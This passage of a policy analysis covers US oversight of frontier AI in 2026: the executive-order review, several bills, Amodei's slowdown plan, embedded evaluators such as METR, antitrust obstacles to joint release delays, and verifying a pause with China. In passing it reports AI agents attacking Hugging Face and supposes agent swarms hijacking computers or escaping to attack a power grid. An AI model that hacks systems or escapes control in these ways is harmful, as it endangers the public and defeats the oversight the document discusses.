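Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would avoid some of the problem.

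| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Score on a classified cyber test | NSA director | Examine the model for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| Amodei's proposal, June | Computing power, then test results on four risks | Government, using outside tests | Block or reverse a release |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Risky action the developer did not intend | Department of Homeland Security | Order a shutdown |
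| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Superintelligence or listed precursor traits | Congress, by defining the traits | Prohibit such systems and pause advanced development |

Penalties also matter, because without them a company might treat a breach as a business expense. Companies face no penalty for staying out of the voluntary review. Amodei's summary of his June proposal mentions no fines, so the main sanction would be losing the ability to release the model. Export law already provides for fines and prison, which helps explain why Anthropic complied within hours with an order it thought was mistaken.

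### Objections to government review

A 30-day review is long when one leading developer's frontier releases have been a median of 49 days apart this year. The review would delay a release less if it ran alongside the company's own tests, but officials want models that are nearly finished, which leaves less time for the two to overlap. They have a good reason, since an evaluation of an early version can soon be out of date. Koser thinks fast releases are a reason for review, because somebody has to measure the risk.

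How much a delay hurts a developer also depends on whether its rivals have to wait. A compulsory rule would delay every leading developer by about the same time, so none would fall behind. If review is voluntary, a company that submits its model may lose up to 30 days to a competitor that doesn't. Informal pressure from the White House reduces the competitor's advantage, but companies can't be sure that officials will press everyone equally.

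That uncertainty raises a more troubling objection, that officials could use the power to reward friends and punish opponents. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after a dispute over military use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Miami Herald. Lawfare called the attempt to blacklist the company "legally dubious". When the government then withdrew Anthropic's newest product through a confidential letter, it was natural to suspect retaliation. Some evidence suggests otherwise, since the original report came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI faced restrictions two weeks later.

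Such suspicions cannot be settled while the criteria are secret. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House how it evaluated models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's, according to 高. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to evaluate models openly, so that people can question its work, Nolan reported. Amodei would limit the power to block releases to the four risks he names and add protections against favouritism.

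Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Given Anthropic's tests, Amazon's method would presumably score low on the first measure. Anthropic is not the ideal author of such a scale because it has just lost a product to a jailbreak, but regulators could adopt the four measures and do the scoring themselves.

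Smaller companies fear that customers will come to prefer models that look "government-approved". Semafor reported that firms that officials did not brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition from the left and right was asking for its release, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

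Publishing the rules would address much of this complaint, and the test itself could stay classified. A high enough threshold would also exempt most small developers. Some may even gain from the current framework, because it excludes open-weight models and so puts fewer obstacles in front of companies trying to catch up.

The same gap weakens the review as a defence against Chinese models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A compulsory American test would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights either. But America would not lose its lead because of a 30-day review or another short release delay. Competition with China is a much stronger argument against the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause development itself.

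### The administration's position in November

Trump softened his tone during the autumn without accepting binding rules. In October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. Reuters reported in early November that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

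A president who holds that view is unlikely to sign Amodei's proposals into law, let alone a ban on superintelligence. But he can intervene in a particular release without a new law, unless a court decides that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers in June.

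## How a joint slowdown could be agreed and checked

A law could make every American developer delay releases, but President Trump opposes binding rules. Without a law, developers would have to agree on what would trigger a delay and what they would hold back. Each would also need to know whether the others were keeping to the agreement, and all would need a plan for dealing with companies and countries that stay out.

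### Anthropic's call for an option to pause

On 4 June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's main worry was recursive self-improvement rather than hacking. It said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development while society and alignment research caught up.

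Some reports presented this as a call to stop, as in SiliconANGLE's headline *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) is closer to the text, because it describes a proposal to work out a coordinated way of pausing. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale five days later. A company can ask for a way to pause without wanting to pause immediately, though releasing the model would have been hypocritical after a demand to stop at once.

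Anthropic did not offer to stop alone. It argued that if one laboratory stopped, another would take the lead and there would still be no wider process for deciding what to do. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes a warning that a slowdown could "leave everyone less safe" if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic had used much the same argument in February to withdraw its promise to pause, though the argument is weaker against a delay of a few weeks.

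Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes Anthropic's conditions for a pause. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles and inspected each other's bases, but conceded that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

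### Amodei's plan of 12 September

By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

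His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not insist on taking the steps in this order. Anthropic could take the first step alone, and promised to, but the other two depend on rivals and governments.

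### What would set a delay off

Developers could tie a joint delay to a capability threshold, but they do not share one. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's cyber tiers use different definitions, and neither company gives a numerical threshold.

People looking at the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations of future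 models, not on observations of current ones. This disagreement between a company and its own reviewer lasted months, and one among six competitors could last much longer.

Tests of the model alone can also miss part of its ability. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A developer's model could therefore test below a threshold while an agent built on it exceeded that threshold.

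A serious accident would be harder to argue about. Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, and companies could turn that into a rule that all of them suspend similar work until they have checked their own systems. But the rule would work only after something had gone wrong, and it would give companies a reason to keep quiet about accidents, since disclosing one would stop their own training too. It would therefore need compulsory reporting or outsiders who can find the accidents.

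### What to hold back

Developers could also agree to wait a fixed time before releasing any major new model. This would avoid most of the argument about how dangerous each model is, but they would still have to decide which releases the wait covers.

| What developers limit | How outsiders could check | What developers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Release of new models | Watch what goes on sale | Train stronger models and use them internally |
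| Training of more capable models | Evaluators inside the company; records of chips and power | Improve the software around existing models |
| Use of a new model for AI research | Access logs inside the company | Do research with the previous model |
| Computing power for AI research | Meters and data-centre accounts | Find more efficient methods |

A joint release delay best suits the problem of unpatched software, and anyone can see whether a company has broken the agreement. In the earlier head-start example, a rival's release on day 20 left 63% of systems exposed. If the leading developers all waited 42 days, the figure would fall to 38%. But a delay would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and it would not slow research.

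Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model in research to improve its successors. A government agency could lengthen it. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

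Amodei and Lifland disagree more about how to slow AI development further. Amodei would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap would be easier to check, because an inspector would count chips and hours rather than decide whether safety has improved enough. But someone would still have to decide what counts as research. A cap that covered safety research would slow the work that the delay was meant to make time for. If safety research were exempt, companies would be tempted to label more of their work as safety research.

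### Evaluators inside the companies

Rivals can see from outside whether a company has delayed a release, but not whether it is complying with other kinds of slowdown. If a company is 95% sure that each of five rivals will comply, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 77% sure that all five will. Amodei therefore calls embedding evaluators in companies the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

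Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to get employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture's work includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

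The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of the company's August report, was based only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could also veto the review or cut any part of it, though it did neither. The company now says it can't veto METR's findings. It can still require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

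Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still had little they could use to check the reasoning. In a joint slowdown, the evaluator would need to disclose less, because rivals would mainly need to know whether Anthropic had stayed within an agreed limit. METR could tell them that without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

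The harshest criticism comes from Gyges (2026), who concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

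Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, and the loss of the veto answers part of the complaint. The evaluators still lack authority, however. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and METR has no power to stop a training run. METR can tell the public that something is wrong, which gives a company that has made public promises some reason to keep them. Accenture raises a different doubt, about conflict of interest, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

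Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet set standards for evaluators' access or reporting, or decided who should pay them. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help with funding, access and independence. Solaiman warned that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare. Common methods would matter even more for a joint deal, because rivals would have to trust that evaluators were judging them all alike.

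There is a small precedent for using the same evaluator at several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which they had not shown one another, and to the models' unedited reasoning. The exercise assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies and did not check any limit on the companies' pace. xAI did not take part.

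### The White House accord

xAI did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
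- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they identify.

The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, though a yearly visit from an auditor might satisfy it. None of the layers limits how fast a company may go. The most useful part of the accord for a joint slowdown may be the promise to meet regularly to set safety standards, since companies could use those meetings to define a common trigger for slowing down. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

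The text says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this, but Trump opposes binding rules, so it is unlikely to happen soon.

### When competitors agree to wait

Competitors can meet to discuss safety standards with little legal risk, but they could break the law by agreeing on release dates. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements among competitors to limit output, and a pact to postpone new products could look a lot like one. Violators risk criminal prosecution, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

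A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to delay releases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without a trial. That delay harmed the public. AI developers would say theirs protected it, but the 1978 ruling suggests that a court might not let them make that argument.

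A company can lawfully decide by itself to wait, and competitors can lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all, as the employees and their companies did in July. Conditional promises carry more legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a printer of coupon inserts, with inviting a rival to collude, because its chief executive had set out pricing terms on a public call with analysts. A developer that announced "we will wait if you do" might face a similar charge, so the law may discourage statements that could make cooperation work. But the Valassis case concerned prices, and nobody knows how a court would treat a short delay for safety.

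The government could reduce the risk in several ways:

- The Justice Department can say in a *business review letter* that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan. This does not stop customers from suing.
- The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence.
- Congress could pass a specific exemption.
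- Congress could order every developer to wait, in which case the companies would need no agreement.

An American antitrust exemption would not apply in the European Union, which has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition. The ban has an exception for agreements that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary.

Amodei acknowledges that some of the most effective forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to a waiver for a few powerful companies, and his objection is a good reason to write any waiver narrowly. A narrow waiver would cover one dangerous capability for a fixed number of weeks, bar discussion of prices and customers, and require an official to attend. It would be much harder to abuse than a general permission to coordinate the pace of AI.

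### China and others outside the deal

An agreement among American developers could hold for weeks without China, but probably not for a year. A joint wait of six weeks is shorter than the smallest estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up with frontier models. After a year, the public would probably have a comparable open-weight model anyway.

Amodei would answer this by seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its supply of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that America has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Chinese officials may be harder to persuade, because they could see the combination as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

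The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, the US government could use the hotline to explain that it was an accident before the Chinese government concluded that it was under attack. But a hotline does not limit training or let either side inspect the other. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles.

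Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike a coalition of democracies. The proposal does not mention a limit on speed, and a group this large may agree only on general principles. But common rules on disclosing incidents would help with an accident trigger, and independent checks would make other promises easier to verify.

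The Toda Peace Institute argues that governance must extend beyond a democratic coalition if the risks are as large as Amodei says. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would be fairer to countries that have no frontier developer but would suffer from an attack. It would also require the leading powers to give up control of a technology they use for defence, and they have shown no sign of wanting to.

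### Whether anyone could verify a global pause

The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE that a global pause would be "practically impossible" because the economic and security stakes are too high for any superpower to stop willingly. He added that data centres and research are much harder to track than nuclear facilities. The Fudan researchers say companies could announce a slowdown and continue in private. Military work makes checking harder still, since several American developers now run models on classified networks that foreign inspectors will not get to see. Models also change so quickly that negotiators might finish an agreement on systems that are already obsolete.

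The Fudan researchers are less convincing when they point to the thousands of start-ups and academic groups that no agreement could cover. Few of these can afford the computing power to train a frontier model, so an agreement could begin with the companies that can. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but inspectors would have much more trouble telling what the chips inside were doing. A country that wanted to cheat could describe a training run as ordinary customer service. Inspectors could already check a cooperative company, but no one has demonstrated a feasible way to check a suspicious rival state.

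### Whether a slowdown favours the leaders

Holger Mueller of Constellation Research said a freeze would help Anthropic keep its lead in selling AI to businesses. Whether he is right depends on the kind of limit. If every company has to slow down by the same proportion, their order stays the same. An agreed temporary cap on capability would answer his objection, because companies that are behind could catch up, but the leader would give up the most and so have less reason to sign.

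Outlook Business reports a more cynical view from Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, who said Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option that it didn't plan to take. The Fudan researchers noted that the company had filed confidentially for its public offering three days before the June call. Marcus's suspicion was fair in June, but Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks counts against it, though a company that accepts a short delay may still not intend to accept a long one.

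### Pacing or pausing

Amodei and Lifland both want compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block dangerous models, but they publicly disagree about whether to pause. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

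Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If Amodei is right, America could gain much of the time it needs through careful pacing and its lead over China. But no American lead is long enough if Lifland is right, and a deal with China is probably necessary. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic view more than he argues for it. Lifland's estimate of "many years" is also a judgement, though, because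 nobody has demonstrated how much time is needed.

Lifland's plan has its own risk, because America would use up its lead while it negotiated. Talks on the INF Treaty began in 1981 and took six years, including a long interruption, whereas America's lead is only about seven months.
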